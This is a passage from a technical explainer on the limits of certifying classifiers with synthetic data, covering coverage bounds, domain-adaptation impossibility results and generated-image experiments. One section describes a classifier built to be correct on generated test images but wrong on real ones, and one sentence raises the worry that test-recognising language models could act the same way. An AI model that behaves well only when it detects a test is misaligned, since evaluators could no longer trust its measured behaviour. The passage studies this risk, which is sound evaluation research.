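This explains the failure in the grid example, where the adversarial classifier is right at every odd thousandth and wrong at every even one. With L_f = 4, a score that changes sign within 0.001 of every generated input is at most 0.004 from zero at each of them. All the radii are then at most 0.001, too small to include the neighbouring real points, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee. A tester could also notice that the classifier puts every probability within 0.1 percentage points of one half.

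To test Theorem 7, Odunlami and colleagues drew synthetic points from a disk of radius 1 and real points from a ring just outside it, between radius 1 and 1.1. The true log-odds were four times a point's height above a horizontal line through the centre, with label probabilities kept between 5% and 95%. They trained networks on 1,000 correctly labelled synthetic points and 1,000 real points with flipped labels, while holding the score's Lipschitz constant below a limit of 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 or infinity. Among the networks with a synthetic excess error of at most 5 percentage points, they looked for the largest real excess error and compared it with the theorem's bound. The test is demanding because it searches for networks that fail on real data.

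Suppose a network's score equals the true log-odds. Near the line, each disk point then has a radius equal to its distance from the line. Every ring point has a disk point within 0.1 of it, so ring points more than about 0.11 from the line lie within some disk point's radius. These make up about 93% of the ring, so the theorem limits the excess error to about 7 percentage points even though the uncovered mass is 100%. If nothing limits how fast the score can change, every radius is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

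### A bound from the average distance

Theorem 12 uses the Wasserstein distance, W, instead of separate radii:

real excess error ≲ √(a + rₙ + L × W)

Here L combines the score's Lipschitz constant with a Lipschitz constant for the true label probabilities, the second multiplied by the sum of the largest possible score and the largest possible log-odds. The proof shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated label probabilities changes by at most L per unit of distance. Moving probability mass from Q to P therefore raises the average divergence by at most L × W.

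For the ideal network in the ring experiment, L is about 9.9 and the Wasserstein distance is about 0.38. Even with a and rₙ at zero, the bound from Theorem 12 exceeds 100% and gives no information, whereas Theorem 7 gave a limit of about 7 percentage points. If the distance were only 0.001, as in the grid example, the same constants would still allow an excess error of 14 percentage points. Odunlami and colleagues call some steps in the proof very pessimistic and recommend Theorem 7 in practice. Theorem 12 has practical appeal because it requires one distance and a few constants, whereas Theorem 7 requires the true log-odds at each generated input.

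### Weaknesses of the smoothness assumption

A developer can measure or enforce the constant for the score, and a simulator may supply the true log-odds at the inputs it produces. But L* also depends on how the labels change between and beyond those inputs. If the team in the worked example assumes that L* is 4 when it is really 12, the true radius is 0.1, half the claimed radius, and no generated case would reveal the mistake.

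*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial to illustrate the difficulty. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.01, so noisy data from that range could fit either. At 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. Neither is steep inside the range, and only the polynomial becomes steep outside it. The paper notes that infinitely many processes agree to within any fixed tolerance on any finite range of training data and differ arbitrarily beyond it. It calls mathematically guaranteed extrapolation in deep learning an unsolved problem.

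Even with the right constants, the radii vanish near a boundary. Neither quotient can exceed the distance to the nearest point where the function in question changes sign, so no generated input can bring a real input on the other side of a boundary within reach. Frozen medicine is on the other side of the true boundary from medicine at 5 °C. Since the team's classifier is wrong about it, no correct version of the theorem could have certified the classifier there. (Theorem 7 does not strictly apply to this example anyway, because shipments at 5 °C and 15 °C are never spoiled and their log-odds are infinite.)

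Distances also become large when inputs consist of many numbers. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, point out that if the training data fill a cube with sides of length 1 and the test data fill one with sides of length 1 + δ, the Wasserstein distance grows like δ√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The same problem affects radii. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Changing each value by 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about an eighth of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, moves the image by about 0.2, the whole radius in the worked example.

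Tightening the limit on the score does not solve this. Dividing a score by ten divides its Lipschitz constant by ten but leaves every radius unchanged. A tight limit also prevents the score from matching the true log-odds. In the ring experiment, the log-odds range from about −2.9 to 2.9 over the disk, while a score with a limit of 0.5 can change by at most 1 from bottom to top. This is harmless for the predicted labels there because the boundary is straight. Where one label occupies only a narrow strip, however, the trained score may miss the strip because it cannot rise and fall quickly enough. Odunlami and colleagues note that the bound in Theorem 12 may therefore be U-shaped, since a tighter limit shrinks the distance term but raises the approximation floor.

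### Extrapolating from known structure

A Lipschitz constant restricts the labels only near generated inputs, but other assumptions can restrict them further away. Adcock and colleagues study regression, the prediction of a number, for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one region determine them elsewhere. They prove that if such a function is bounded, the test error goes to zero as training data accumulate, even if every test case lies outside the training support. How far the test region may extend beyond the training region depends on how smooth the function is. With infinitely many variables, the extension may grow without limit from one variable to the next if the function becomes smooth enough in the later ones. Many solutions of differential equations have this property, so the result suits physical simulation. Such smoothness is much harder to defend as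 an assumption about a rule that assigns labels to photographs or conversations.

Another approach is to assume that a rule combines separate features in a known way. Dong and Ma (2023), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, consider models that add up a separate, arbitrary function of each feature. If each feature on its own has roughly the same distribution in training and in use, such a model can extrapolate to combinations absent from training. The features must also vary separately enough in the training data, a condition the paper states in terms of their covariance. The two loggers that share a sensor would fail this condition because their readings always agree, so the data cannot show which part of an effect belongs to which logger. Dong and Ma describe their assumptions as "stylized".

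A sum of separate functions leaves out interactions, such as two drugs that are harmless alone but dangerous together. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) allow some interactions and predict the effects of combinations from data in which only one factor is active at a time. Their method relies on random noise entering before the interaction takes effect, so that the spread of that noise in single-factor data carries information about larger combined doses. The neural networks they use in practice do not enforce all the assumptions of the proof. They also write that single-factor data do not easily show whether the chosen number of interaction terms matters, and that testing on other data is a better guide.

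Another structural result deals with classifiers directly. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, use pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds. The training data contain three of the four combinations and lack waterbirds on land. If the logarithm of an image's probability is a sum of one term for the bird and one for the background, apart from a constant, the missing combination follows by arithmetic:

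waterbird on land = landbird on land − landbird on water + waterbird on water

Their method learns the terms from the three known groups and adjusts the classifier to allow for the fourth. They prove that it recovers the best possible classifier for every combination that such sums can produce, if training is perfect and the developer knows how common each combination is in use. They also prove that no method is guaranteed to work beyond those combinations under the same assumptions. Three attributes of 100 values each give a million combinations. The theorem's formula requires about 15,200 randomly chosen ones for a better than 90% chance of reaching all million.

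Unlike in Theorem 4, the training data here formally cover all images, because Mahajan and colleagues assume that every combination of attributes can produce any image with some tiny probability. The data instead lack one of the combinations, and adding it changes how likely each label is for a given image, which covariate shift does not allow.

Each test of the method removed one group from the training data but kept it in the test data. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on its worst group, averaged over the choice of removed group.

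| Data set | Ordinary training, one group removed | Their method, one group removed | Their method, all groups present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | 39.0% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 7.5% | 58.7% | 74.7% |

These large gains make structural assumptions the most promising way to extend a classifier beyond its training data. On NICO++, an image collection with 360 groups, the gain was much smaller, from 35.3% to 40.3%. The proof gives the same guarantee in every case, that the classifier will be the best possible, so a developer could not have used it to predict that the method would reach 82% on faces and 59% on sentence pairs. Mahajan and colleagues measured these figures on labelled examples of the groups they had removed.

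## What unlabelled real inputs can and cannot add

Real inputs are often much cheaper than real labels. Suppose the medicine company has now shipped its first 1,000 packages. The team has the temperature readings from the returned loggers, but nobody has analysed the contents, so it does not know which packages are spoiled. It therefore has labelled cases from the simulator (Q) and unlabelled inputs from reality (P). From these, it can estimate how often real inputs fall outside the simulator's support, but not how often the classifier is wrong on those inputs.

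### Estimating the uncovered mass

Suppose 37 of the 1,000 loggers recorded −5 °C, which the simulator never produces, and 152 recorded 25 °C. If the shipments are independent draws from P, the estimated uncovered mass is 3.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 5.1%. Hot shipments are unlikely to make up more than 17.6% of the total. In simulation, the classifier misjudges 1% of them, so covered inputs add at most about 0.18 percentage points to the real error. Adding the upper limits gives a real error of at most about 5.3% with 95% confidence, whereas the team could not have ruled out 100% before the loggers came back.

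More readings would lower this limit only to 5.15%, because they don't show how many frozen packages are spoiled. If none of the 1,000 loggers had recorded −5 °C, the team could have put the uncovered mass below about 0.3%.

The count works because the team can name the missing region and knows that nothing else is missing. Counting snowy scenes among real photographs gives the share of snowy scenes, but the generator may also miss fog or night, so the uncovered mass may be larger than that share. Looking for exact matches doesn't help either, because hardly any real photograph matches a generated one pixel for pixel, even if the generator could have produced it. A real-versus-synthetic detector can search for differences that nobody has named.

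Once someone has described the region in words, software can count the inputs that fall in it. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) used a model that scores how well an image matches a text description. In a set of 964 trail-camera images, 100 of them taken at night, the model marked 99 as night images, with 95% precision. It was less precise on a set of driving images with 100 rainy scenes, where it marked 92 images as rainy but only 78% of those were. The total was still nearly right because false alarms and misses almost cancelled out.

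### Three assumptions about real and synthetic data

A developer might hope to use unlabelled real inputs to do more than count. In the theory of domain adaptation, a learner receives labelled cases from Q and unlabelled inputs from P, and must produce a classifier with a low error under P. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make this possible:

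1. The real and synthetic inputs have similar distributions.
2. Some classifier in the model class has a low error on both real and synthetic data.
3. The labelling rule is the same for both (covariate shift).

They measured similarity with the HΔH-divergence, where H is the model class. For any two classifiers in H, the set of inputs on which they disagree has one probability under P and another under Q. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these probabilities across all pairs. In the medicine team's cut-off program, the cut-offs at 15 °C and 25 °C disagree only at 15 °C, which has a probability of 30% in reality and 40% in the simulator. No other pair gives a larger difference, so the divergence is 0.2.

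The divergence can be tiny even when the uncovered mass is 100%. In the grid example, the real inputs are the even thousandths and the synthetic inputs are the odd thousandths. Two cut-off classifiers disagree on an interval of inputs, and any interval contains almost equal numbers of even and odd points, so the divergence is only 0.004.

Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, showed that the divergence can be estimated from unlabelled samples and gave a bound for every classifier in H:

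real error ≤ synthetic error + ½ divergence + λ

Here λ is the lowest sum of real and synthetic error that any single classifier in H achieves. For the medicine team's classifier, the bound is 0.1% + 10% + 4.25% = 14.35%, while the real error is 4.15%. The team can estimate the first two terms, but λ depends on real labels.

Estimating the divergence also requires a lot of data. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of the bound with an allowance for sampling error. For cut-off classifiers at 95% confidence, that allowance is about 55 percentage points with 1,000 unlabelled inputs each from the synthetic and real data, and 2.3 points with a million each. Richer classes of classifier need more data. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) notes that this bound, unusually, gives a guarantee outside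 the synthetic support, but that it does so by limiting the capacity of the model class and does not hold for classes such as neural networks.

### Why no learner can manage without the first two assumptions

The grid also shows what can happen when the inputs are similar and the labelling rule is shared, but we don't assume that any classifier is accurate on both kinds of data. Suppose every synthetic case, at an odd thousandth, has label 0. The real inputs, at even thousandths, might all have label 0 or all have label 1. Both possibilities satisfy covariate shift, because no input occurs in both distributions. As in the earlier two-rule argument, any classifier's errors under the two possibilities add up to 100%, and the unlabelled real inputs don't help a learner or an evaluator tell which one holds. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that for every learner and every sample size, some labelling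 rule gives the learner a real error of at least 50% at least half the time.

Covariate shift alone doesn't imply that the even points share their neighbours' label. Most people would guess that they do, but that guess requires a smoothness assumption.

In a second construction, some classifier is still good on both kinds of data, but the real and synthetic inputs are no longer similar. Synthetic inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Their label is 1 below 85, 0 from 85 to 95, and 1 above 95. Each classifier in the model class outputs 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. All real inputs lie between 95 and 100, interleaved with the synthetic inputs there without coinciding with any of them. As before, the real inputs either all have label 1 or all have label 0.

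If the real label is 1, the classifier that always answers 1 makes no errors on real data and has a synthetic error of 10%. If the real label is 0, a cut-off at 85 makes no errors on real data and has a synthetic error of 5%. In either case, some classifier does well on both kinds of data, but the learner can't tell which one. Narrowing the intervals brings that classifier's synthetic error as close to zero as desired.

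The first two assumptions together are enough for learning, even with the simplest algorithm. Ben-David and colleagues call covariate shift "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting, since it can't replace either of them and adds nothing when both hold. Dong, Liu and Mao (2026) proved in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that no learner's error can fall below a limit set by the uncertainty about real labels that remains after the learner has seen both samples.

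### When reweighting helps and when it harms

A developer with unlabelled real inputs can reweight the synthetic cases so that they resemble the real ones, then train on the reweighted set. In the example with inputs from 0 to 100, ordinary training chooses a cut-off at 85, because its synthetic error is 5% and that of always answering 1 is 10%. Reweighting makes only the synthetic cases above 95 count. They all have label 1, so the learner now chooses to answer 1 everywhere. The real error depends on a label that the developer doesn't have:

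| Label of all real inputs | Real error after ordinary training | Real error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

The unlabelled inputs are the same in both rows, so we can't tell from them whether reweighting will help. This is consistent with the earlier correction for wrong proportions, which needs a finite density ratio. Here the real and synthetic inputs never coincide, so the ratio isn't finite, and reweighting only matches the share of cases in each interval.

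Ben-David and colleagues add that if the generator gave every missing point a very small probability, the density ratio would be finite but the outcome would not change.

### Sample sizes that grow with the number of possible inputs

Even good coverage does not always make unlabelled inputs informative. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied a case in which the density ratio is at most 2 and a very simple class contains a perfect classifier for the real data. They proved that the required sample still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs, N, increases. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the condition under which every learner fails:

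labelled cases + unlabelled inputs < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N)

Here ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. If both are 10% and there are a trillion possible inputs, the learner needs at least about 775,000 cases. For black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, it needs more than 10³⁸ cases.

The proof splits the N possible inputs at random into two equal halves. Inputs in one half all have label 0, and inputs in the other all have label 1. The generator draws from both halves, while real inputs all come from one. Even a learner that knows this can tell which half is real only if some input appears in both the labelled synthetic sample and the real sample. Such a match is unlikely when the samples are much smaller than √N, just as two people in a small group seldom share a birthday.

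In the same work, Ben-David and Urner give a method that nearly matches this lower limit in some settings. Its sample consists mostly of unlabelled real inputs, and it needs only the usual number of labelled cases. Unlabelled inputs are therefore provably useful, though a learner may need impractically many.

In *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018) object that the 2012 theorem shows only that some tasks are hard. The labels in its construction follow no pattern, so a learner would struggle even if the training and test distributions were identical. They prove that a class that is efficiently learnable without a shift remains so under covariate shift if the density ratio is at most w, though learning it takes polynomially more samples. Their proof uses the inequality from the discussion of full coverage, that real error is at most w times synthetic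 error.

This is a fair reply to anyone who reads the theorem as saying that domain adaptation is hopeless, but it assumes that the synthetic support contains the real one. Pagnoni and colleagues accept that learning can be impossible when the two do not overlap. The reply also assumes that the class contains a perfect classifier for the synthetic data, whereas Ben-David and Urner assume one only for the real data. Ben-David had already granted the easier case and noted that it requires no real inputs. The reply therefore helps only developers whose generator covers reality well, and Pagnoni and colleagues concede that even they may need orders of magnitude more data.

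### A bound with a term for uncovered data

*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) proves a bound that explicitly accounts for the region outside the synthetic support. The bound applies to a weighted collection of classifiers, from which the system picks one at random for each input. Suppose two classifiers drawn this way judge the same input. Either exactly one is wrong, in which case they disagree, or both are wrong, or neither is. The average error of the collection is therefore half the rate of disagreement plus the rate at which both are wrong.

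Measuring disagreement takes no labels, so a developer can do it on real inputs. The rate of joint mistakes does require labels, and the developer has them only for synthetic cases. If C is the largest density ratio on the synthetic support, one form of the bound is

average real error ≤ ½ disagreement on real inputs + C × joint error on synthetic cases + η

The last term, η, is the share of real data outside the synthetic support multiplied by the worst error of any classifier in the class on that data, so it is at most the share itself. Suppose two randomly drawn classifiers disagree on 2% of real inputs and are both wrong on 0.1% of synthetic cases, C is 1.5, and 5% of real data lie outside the support. With η at its maximum of 5%, the bound is 1% + 0.15% + 5% = 6.15%.

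Disagreement between classifiers on real inputs can warn a developer about unfamiliar cases, but agreement is only weak evidence that the classifiers are right. Several copies of the medicine team's classifier would all pass every frozen shipment, so their disagreement would be zero and only η would account for their mistakes. Germain and colleagues assume that η is small, and say that under covariate shift it may be possible to estimate it by density estimation on unlabelled data. This is practical when the inputs are a few temperatures but much harder when they are images.

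### Why matching learned features does not remove the term

When too much real data lies outside the synthetic support, Germain and colleagues suggest projecting real and synthetic inputs into a new space where they overlap more. Developers often do this by training a neural network whose internal features have similar distributions for both. The share of real data outside the synthetic support can then fall to zero in feature space without the classifier improving.

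Suppose the medicine team reduces each temperature to a single feature, whether it is at least 20 °C. Both values of the feature occur in the simulator, so the uncovered mass falls to zero and the density ratio is at most 1.5. But frozen packages now share the value "not hot" with packages at 5 °C and 15 °C. None of the simulated packages with that value are spoiled, but 4.7% of the real ones are. The labelling rule now differs between P and Q, and the real error is still 4.15%. The feature also makes the problem harder to fix, because no classifier that uses only this feature can separate frozen packages from good ones.

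Matching real and synthetic features more closely can even force errors when the two kinds of data contain different proportions of each label. Zhao et al. (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, prove that any method that learns matched features then has a lower limit on its combined real and synthetic error.

In the medicine example, 18.85% of real packages and 9.9% of simulated ones are spoiled. If the features had the same distribution in both datasets, any classifier using them would mark the same share of packages as spoiled in each. Its error rate on each dataset is at least the difference between the share it marks as spoiled and the share that is spoiled. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 8.95%, so one of them is at least about 4.5%.

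### Generated night images that looked right to the measures

Hashemi and colleagues tried to fill a gap in coverage and then check the result without labels. Night scenes were rare in their test sets of trail-camera and driving images, so they fine-tuned an image generator for each set to turn day images into night ones. They then used several measures to compare the generated images with real night images in a neural network's feature space. One measure, drift, is lower when two sets of images are more alike. In the trail-camera set, drift from real night images was 0.104 for generated images and 0.290 for day images. In the driving set, it was 0.122 and 0.514.

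They then tested models trained on real images taken either by day only or by day and night. As a control, they swapped the two generators, so each data set received night images in the other's style. Higher scores are better. The trail-camera task is to detect whether an animal is present, and the driving task is to locate objects.

| Task and training data | Real day | Generated night | Night from swapped generator | Real night |
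|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail camera, day only | 0.711 | 0.100 | 0.282 | 0.073 |
| Trail camera, day and night | 0.694 | 0.452 | 0.341 | 0.445 |
| Driving, day only | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.354 |
| Driving, day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 | 0.409 | 0.411 |

The measures were informative for the trail cameras, where the swapped images looked worse and gave misleading scores, but not for driving. The swapped driving images had a drift of 0.949, much worse than ordinary day images, yet the scores on them were within 0.012 of those on real night images.

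Hashemi and colleagues also write that detection was worse on the generated driving images than on the real ones they imitated, despite good drift and coverage. The night-only scores hardly support this, because they differ by at most 0.018 and the higher score came from the generated images. The gap appears in the complete test sets of day and night images, where the two detectors scored 0.403 and 0.417 with generated night images, against 0.427 and 0.443 with real ones.

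The augmented tests still correctly ranked the model trained on day and night images above the day-only model, whereas the original tests had ranked the day-only model higher. Generated images are therefore useful for choosing between models even when the scores are slightly off. But the generators were trained on real night images, and checking which scores were accurate required labelled night images. A team with no photographs of the missing conditions could not train the generators this way or check the scores.

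### Refusing to answer

A classifier can avoid some mistakes on unfamiliar inputs by passing them to a person. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that uses labelled training cases and unlabelled test inputs. The method trains a classifier, then searches the model class for other classifiers that agree with it on almost all the training cases but disagree on many test inputs. It abstains on the inputs where they disagree. If the true labelling rule is in a class of limited complexity and the samples are large enough, the method makes few mistakes on test inputs and abstains on few inputs from the training distribution. This guarantee holds for any distribution of test inputs, but it does not limit how many of them the method abstains on.

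In one version of the medicine example, 10% of real shipments freeze and temperature fully determines the label. A program that stores a separate label for each temperature can represent two classifiers that fit every simulated case but disagree at −5 °C. The method therefore gives no label for frozen shipments and labels the rest correctly. A pharmacist must then inspect the frozen 10%.

The cut-off program does worse. Only "spoiled at or above 25 °C" fits every simulated case, so it has no rival, and the method passes the frozen shipments instead of declining to classify them. The guarantee doesn't apply because no cut-off can mark both frozen and hot shipments as spoiled, so the true rule is outside the class. Neither the simulated labels nor the unlabelled real temperatures show this. A very expressive class has the opposite problem because it contains a rival for almost any input missing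 from the training data, and the method may decline to classify familiar inputs too unless the samples are enormous.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) lets the learner reject a whole test distribution instead. The learner compares the training cases with unlabelled test inputs, then either rejects or returns a classifier that must have low test error. It must accept when the two input distributions are the same, so it cannot simply reject every time. The paper gives efficient algorithms for several classes, including decision trees and classifiers with a flat boundary, when the training inputs follow certain standard distributions such as the Gaussian.

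Accepting a classifier in this way certifies low real error without real labels, provided that some classifier in the class fits both the training and the test data. On the grid of odd and even thousandths, a test that compares the shares of synthetic and real inputs in each interval would accept, because the shares are almost equal. But if the real inputs all have label 1 and the synthetic ones all have label 0, no cut-off fits both sets, and the accepted classifier can be wrong on every real input.

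## Cats and bears redrawn by four image generators

The gaps in a modern image generator are harder to identify than the missing frost in the medicine simulator, because the generator's pictures often pass for photographs. Odunlami and colleagues used such generators to test how much real and generated images overlap, whether an adversarial classifier exists for them, and how ordinary networks behave.

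### Redrawing 10,400 photographs

Odunlami and colleagues took four big-cat categories and four bear categories, with 1,300 photographs in each, from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. A vision-language model wrote a caption for every photograph, and the captions served as prompts for four image generators. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each redrew all 10,400 photographs. HunyuanImage 3.0 needs much more computing power and redrew only 1,000. The four generators produced 32,200 images in total.

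Because of the captions, the real and generated images show roughly the same things, so the experiment isolates differences in how the images look. It can't measure the harm from a generator that omits a whole kind of scene, as the medicine simulator omits freezing.

The paper's theory has two labels. Odunlami and colleagues do not say which two they used here, but the even split and the "inverted" labels described below suggest they were cat and bear.

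### A detector for generated images

For their first test, they trained a detector to distinguish real images from synthetic ones. They built it on V-JEPA, a network whose original training data did not include ImageNet and therefore contained none of the photographs. They measured the detector's accuracy within each category and averaged the results. Accuracy was nearly perfect, though below 100%, for all four generators, and they conclude that real and generated images probably have mostly separate supports.

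By their Remark 6, the uncovered mass is 100% if and only if some detector separates real from generated inputs without error. If all real data are uncovered, some set of inputs has probability one under the real distribution and zero under the generator, so a detector that marks exactly that set as real never errs. Conversely, if a detector never errs, the set of inputs it marks as real has those same probabilities, so all real data are uncovered.

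The remark requires perfect detection over both whole distributions, and a finite sample can't establish that. A generator could produce images that the detector always recognises, except that one time in a billion it outputs a fresh draw from the real distribution. Its support would cover the whole real distribution, so the uncovered mass would be zero. But a sample of 10,400 of its images would almost certainly contain no such draw, and the detector would score 100%.

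High accuracy does establish a large total variation distance. Let A be the set of inputs that the detector marks as real. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on real and generated images:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P(A) + 1 − Q(A)] ≤ ½ × (1 + total variation distance)

The inequality holds because P(A) − Q(A) can't exceed the total variation distance. A balanced accuracy of 99% therefore means a distance of at least 0.98. We can't draw this conclusion from ordinary accuracy when one kind of image is more common. With 10,400 photographs and HunyuanImage's 1,000 pictures, a detector that always answered "real" would be right 91% of the time. Odunlami and colleagues advise caution in comparing HunyuanImage with the other generators.

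A good detector also weakens any guarantee based on coverage. The earlier bound on real error was C × synthetic error + m, where C is the largest density ratio on covered inputs and m is the uncovered mass. The same reasoning applied to the set A gives P(A) ≤ C × Q(A) + m. If the detector flags 99% of real images and 1% of generated ones, then

0.99 ≤ 0.01 × C + m

A tester who assumes that the generator misses nothing (m = 0) must therefore use a C of at least 99, so a synthetic error of 0.1% can't certify a real error below 9.9%. Assuming a larger m lowers the smallest possible C but raises the overall bound. The detector can't be used to tell whether the generator never produces real-looking images or produces them very rarely, but the bound is weak in both cases.

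### From a detector to an adversarial classifier

A developer with such a detector could build an adversarial classifier in a few lines of code. Suppose the labels contain no noise and the developer also has a cat-or-bear classifier that is always right. The new program gives the correct label when the detector outputs "generated" and the opposite label when it outputs "real". The detector outputs "real" for 99% of real images and 1% of generated ones, so the program's real error is 99% and its synthetic error is 1%.

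This argument holds even when the synthetic data covers all the real data, whereas in Theorem 4 all the errors occur in a region the synthetic data doesn't cover. Suppose a generator outputs a fresh sample from the real distribution one time in a hundred and an easily recognised image otherwise. It covers all the real data, but the program can be wrong on every real image and still have a synthetic error of 1%.

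The argument also holds when the underlying classifier is imperfect. If it errs on 3% of real images and 2% of generated ones, the program's real error is at least 96% and its synthetic error at most 3%. An ordinary model class is enough, since one neural network can contain the classifier, the detector and the step that reverses the answer. There is a worry that language models that recognise tests could work the same way.

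Odunlami and colleagues trained an adversarial network on generated images with correct labels and photographs with inverted labels. They report an error of up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on photographs.

This network can also serve as a detector if we give it an image whose correct label we know and mark the image as real when the network answers wrongly. This rule would have a balanced accuracy of about 99.4%, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.98. The adversarial network and the detector therefore largely measure the same separation. Odunlami and colleagues treat the network as further evidence that the supports are mostly separate. They argue that if the generator covered reality, correct and inverted labels would conflict as the synthetic sample grew, and no model could combine a low synthetic error with a high real one. But the labels conflict only on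 generated images that look real. If these are 1% of the generator's output, a network can get all of them wrong and still have a synthetic error of only 1%.

All this depends on testing with held-out images, which the network did not see in training. A large network can memorise 10,400 inverted labels, and its error on those same photographs would then be 100% even if the generator reproduced reality exactly. Memorisation doesn't help on new images, because every classifier has the same expected error on P and Q when the two are identical. Odunlami and colleagues write that they evaluated their ninety ordinary networks on "held-out test sets like before". "Like before" implies that the detector and the adversarial network were also tested on held-out images, but the paper doesn't include a separate statement for either. It also doesn't give the test set sizes, so the 99.25% figure comes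 without a margin of error. With a test set of 1,040 photographs, for instance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 98.5% to 99.7%.

Odunlami and colleagues don't identify which differences the networks use. ImageNet photographs come from many cameras and have been compressed and resized, and the paper doesn't describe any attempt to reproduce these effects in the generated images. If the detector mainly picks up compression, a developer could reduce the difference by compressing the generated images too. But any reliable difference that remains is enough for the program above, even one unrelated to cats or bears.

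### Why generated images may miss real ones

Older image generators probably fill fewer dimensions than real data. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones, and the second often does so easily. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou traced this to the missing dimensions.

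Suppose the generator turns 100 random numbers into a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 values. The network can bend and stretch the space of inputs but can't add dimensions to it, so its images form a set with at most 100 dimensions inside a 12,288-dimensional space. Real photographs probably also form a low-dimensional set, since almost every random combination of pixel values looks like static. Two such sets in a large space usually intersect only in a set of even lower dimension, just as two curves on a sheet of paper usually cross at single points. If real and generated images both have zero probability of falling in that intersection, some detector can tell them apart perfectly.

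Diffusion models start from noise with as many values as their output, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. But Stable Diffusion and many similar systems generate a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into a larger number of pixel values. Like the older generators, the decoder can't add dimensions.

Captions may also contribute. A caption of a few sentences describes the animal and its surroundings but includes little about the lens, the sensor or the exact lighting. The generator fills in these details from what it has learned, and the results may vary less than real photographs do.

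### Ninety ordinary networks

The main objection to this is that nobody trains a classifier on inverted labels. To see what ordinary training produces, Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks from 14 families on generated images alone, then tested them on held-out real and generated images. The families include several kinds of convolutional network, vision transformers, plain multilayer networks and networks with random wiring. Within each family, they chose features such as depth, width and activation function at random.

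For each generator, the synthetic and real errors of the 90 networks lay close to a straight line. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a linear fit on synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error (r² = 0.92). This supports using synthetic tests to compare very different models.

Odunlami and colleagues attribute the result to inductive biases, the tendencies that an architecture and a training method have regardless of the data. A simpler cause may contribute. In ordinary training every image is generated, so the traces that a detector finds are in all of them and barely help to distinguish cats from bears. Training therefore does little to make the network change its answer when the traces are absent. The adversarial network learned to do so from real photographs with inverted labels, which no ordinary developer would supply. This explanation fails if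 some trace occurs mostly with one label. If a generator gave only its bears a certain fur texture, a network could learn the texture and miss real bears.

### Accuracy on the line

Researchers had already found such lines in shifts between real data sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on new cases from its training source with its accuracy on a shifted data set. In a synthetic test, the generated images correspond to the training source and the photographs to the shifted data set.

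Other researchers had built new test sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, by imitating the original procedure. Across 1,060 models, accuracies on the original test set and one of the new ones followed a line with an r² of 0.997. For satellite images from later years, r² was 0.984 across 162 models. In another task, models had to estimate the position of household objects in rendered images. When Miller and colleagues changed the lighting and textures, r² was 0.975 across 39 models. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

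The lines are straight only after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve where that share of the area lies to the left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which such lines arise. Each of two classes is a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with spread σ. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and the spread by γ, and it also moves the centres by a length β in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

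|probit(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) × probit(original accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so the move hardly affects the classifier's answers. Suppose α is 0.7, β is 0.5, γ and σ are 1, and there are 100,000 dimensions. An original accuracy of 95% then becomes 87.5%, and with 95% confidence the deviation is less than 0.1 percentage points.

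The relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the direction. This helps explain how Odunlami's two kinds of network can coexist. The adversarial network learned from photographs how they differ from generated images, information the ordinary networks did not have. The model is only an analogy because its Gaussian clouds overlap everywhere, so the uncovered mass is zero.

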